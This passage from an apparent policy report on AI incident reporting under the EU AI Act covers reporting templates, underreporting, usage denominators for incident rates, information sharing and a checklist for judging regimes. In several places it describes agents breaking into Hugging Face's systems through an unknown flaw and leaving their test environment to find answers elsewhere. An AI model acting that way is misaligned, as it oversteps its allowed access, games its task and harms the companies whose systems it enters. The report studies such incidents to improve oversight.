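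| Is any harm continuing? | Probably, through the end date | No |
| What is still uncertain? | Gaps in the facts, but not necessarily in knowledge of the model's risks | No |

A developer in California may write more than the minimum, but a report could meet that minimum while answering almost none of these questions. The EU template covers causes and earlier warning signs much better.

The most serious gap in the Commission's template is that it omits how the company learned of the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A report could describe every step the agents took and leave that out, although it is probably the best evidence about OpenAI's monitoring. It is not unusual for people, rather than automated monitors, to report incidents. A study of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that this happened in 38.3 percent of cases.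 *FLARE-AI* (2026) includes how a problem was discovered among the categories it uses to audit existing forms. The Commission could add that category to its template, along with the dates on which the company noticed the incident and warned the victims.

No form will cover every question, so Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers as well as the right to specify what a report contains. The AI Office already has such powers, so the gaps in its template delay its access to information more than they prevent it. A state agency that has only the reports it receives depends much more on the form.

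### Incidents that never reach the authority

Even a perfect form can't help with incidents that nobody reports. The best-known evidence of underreporting comes from medicines. In a 2006 review, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir examined 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported by doctors and others with the number found by more thorough methods. The median share that went unreported was 94 percent. At that rate, 60 reports to a regulator would represent about 1,000 cases. In the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

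These figures do not carry over directly to AI, because most of the studies concerned voluntary reports and Article 55 imposes a legal duty. But compulsory reporting has gaps too. American manufacturers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction. Everhart and colleagues (2025), in *The BMJ*, checked more than four million of these reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. About 71 percent arrived on time and about 14 percent arrived late, most of those by more than six months. The rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late.

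Companies may also use any exception the law gives them. Wei and Heim describe a study of American states that exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

Collecting reports from several sources helps an authority learn of more incidents. The US aviation authority hears of 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, according to one estimate that Wei and Heim cite. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. AI has fewer such sources so far. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Six of the frameworks clearly described channels for reporting problems, though the other developers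 may have channels that their frameworks don't mention.

Someone harmed by a chatbot will also probably complain to the company whose app they used, which may not have developed the model. In a European Commission poll, 81 percent of consumers who had reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told an authority. Contracts or the law should therefore require the app's company to pass serious complaints on to the model's provider.

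### Why a count of incidents needs a denominator

An incident total is of little use for judging safety unless readers also know how much people used the product. American crash data for automated vehicles have this problem. In 2021 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes with driver assistance over roughly ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of them and Honda for 90.

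Nobody could tell from the crash totals whose system was safer, because companies did not have to report how many miles people had driven with the systems switched on. Tesla had a very large number of such cars on the road. Part of its high total also reflected better detection, because its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, whereas some competitors had to wait for a customer to complain.

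The same problem would arise with AI agents. Suppose two providers each report 12 break-ins by agents in a quarter, all during tasks that gave the agents access to outside systems.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 12 |
| All agent tasks | 40 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 0.3 | 6 |
| Tasks with access to outside systems | 1 million | 2 million |
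| Incidents per million such tasks | 12 | 6 |
| Estimated incidents, including unreported ones | 13 | 40 |
| Estimated incidents per million such tasks | 13 | 20 |

Among tasks where agents had access to outside systems and could have broken into them, A's incident rate is twice B's. Measured against all tasks, B's rate is 20 times A's, because most of A's agents had no such access.

The last two rows also allow for incidents that the providers missed. Suppose security researchers, working separately, found ten incidents at each provider. Nine of the ten at A were already among its reports, but only three of the ten at B were. If the provider found n₁ incidents, outsiders found n₂ and both found m, a standard estimate of the true total is

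n₁ · n₂ / m

That gives about 13 incidents for A (12 · 10 / 9) and 40 for B (12 · 10 / 3). B is again the more dangerous, because it found only about 30 percent of its incidents.

The estimate is rough. If the researchers had found four of B's reported incidents instead of three, the total would be 30. It also assumes the two searches were independent, so if both mainly found the obvious cases, the true total is higher than the estimate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends public support for independent incident databases, partly to check what companies report, and this calculation is one way to do that.

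None of the proposals supplies a good denominator for calculating incident rates. The OECD form has an optional scale for how widely a system is used, from a pilot project to use across sectors or countries. CSET's "exposed population size" counts the people harmed, despite its name. The EU template has no field for usage.

A regulator should collect usage figures separately from incident reports, because it also needs them from providers that report no incidents. A short quarterly return giving the number of agent tasks by type of access would be enough. If a provider considers exact figures a trade secret, it could give ranges. In the example, a range of 0.5 to 1.5 million risky tasks for A would still put its rate of reported incidents between 8 and 24 per million.

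Providers would also have to count incidents the same way. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and no common rule exists. If an agent enters three companies' servers in one night, that could count as one incident or three. The simplest solution is to record both the number of agent runs and the number of victims.

### Who should receive the information

A report should serve affected companies first, by telling them which of their systems the agents entered and what the agents took. The Next Web's *Hugging Face's CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has demanded that OpenAI hand over the incident's traces, the record of what the agents did. A victim has a strong claim to the parts of that record about its own systems, but a weaker claim to the rest.

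Other regulators need reports that fall within their field. In the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center accepts reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and forwards each to the right agency. American cybersecurity reporting, by contrast, is split among at least 45 requirements at 22 federal agencies, by Wei and Heim's count. Some of the requirements are duplicates, and the split makes it hard to combine the data. The AI Office could forward reports of AI incidents in the EU, for example by alerting cybersecurity authorities to an attack.

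Incident reports are relevant to foreign governments because the largest developers are American and have customers around the world. Arnold and Llerena point out that the United States could benefit from the Commission's power to share confidential information abroad.

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The framework was secret. A bill that Congressman Nathaniel Moran proposed in June would require companies to report breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to The Next Web.

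Researchers and the public can find things that officials miss. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face intrusion came from outside experts and from employees of OpenAI and its competitors, working from public facts. To study trends, researchers need data in a standard, machine-readable format, with names removed.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A report may describe a software flaw that other attackers could use, and its logs may contain customers' data or details of how the developer trains its models. Companies may also write less if they expect publication. Wei and Heim distinguish security weaknesses, which are risky to share, from safety hazards, which others need to know about to learn from them.

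In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing its details before a fix existed would have put other companies at risk. The agents also left their test environment to look for the answers elsewhere. Every developer running similar tests needed to know that immediately, and sharing it would have given criminals little help.

Secrecy should therefore cover only particular details for a limited time, and the authority should decide when it ends, because companies have an interest in extending it. Wei and Heim note that American manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. A reasonable default would be to publish a summary of each serious incident within a few months, and the technical details once they are no longer dangerous.

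### A checklist for judging a reporting regime

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes criteria for rating incident reporting. They cover whether an official channel and a legal duty exist, whether reports explicitly include near misses, and whether institutions have formal arrangements for sharing information or notifying the public. They also cover whether authorities have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024, which is the hardest criterion to meet by adopting rules alone.

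These criteria establish whether a regime exists and operates, and the questions below address whether its reports are useful. The right-hand column shows the situation in the EU for general-purpose models in early December 2026.

| Question | A good answer | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Can others protect themselves after the first report? | It names the model and how the harm happened, and the company has warned the victims | Partly; the template has no field for warnings to victims |
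| Can the authority judge the company's monitoring? | The report states who noticed the incident and when | Not from the template |
| Can investigators find the cause? | Full logs exist and the authority can obtain them | Yes, if the provider has kept them |
| Can readers tell facts from guesses? | Each figure is marked as known, estimated or unknown | Partly; providers must record what they do not know |
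| Can the authority calculate a rate? | All providers regularly report usage and count incidents in the same way | No |
| Does anyone look for missing reports? | The authority compares them with complaints, outside research and whistleblowers' accounts | It has the channels, but no public results |
| Do reports reach the people who can act on them? | The authority forwards them by default | It may share them, but under confidentiality rules |
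| Does the public learn anything? | Regular totals and summaries of serious cases | Article 55 does not require publication |
| Do reports change anything? | The authority can point to a warning or a new test that resulted from one | No public example yet |
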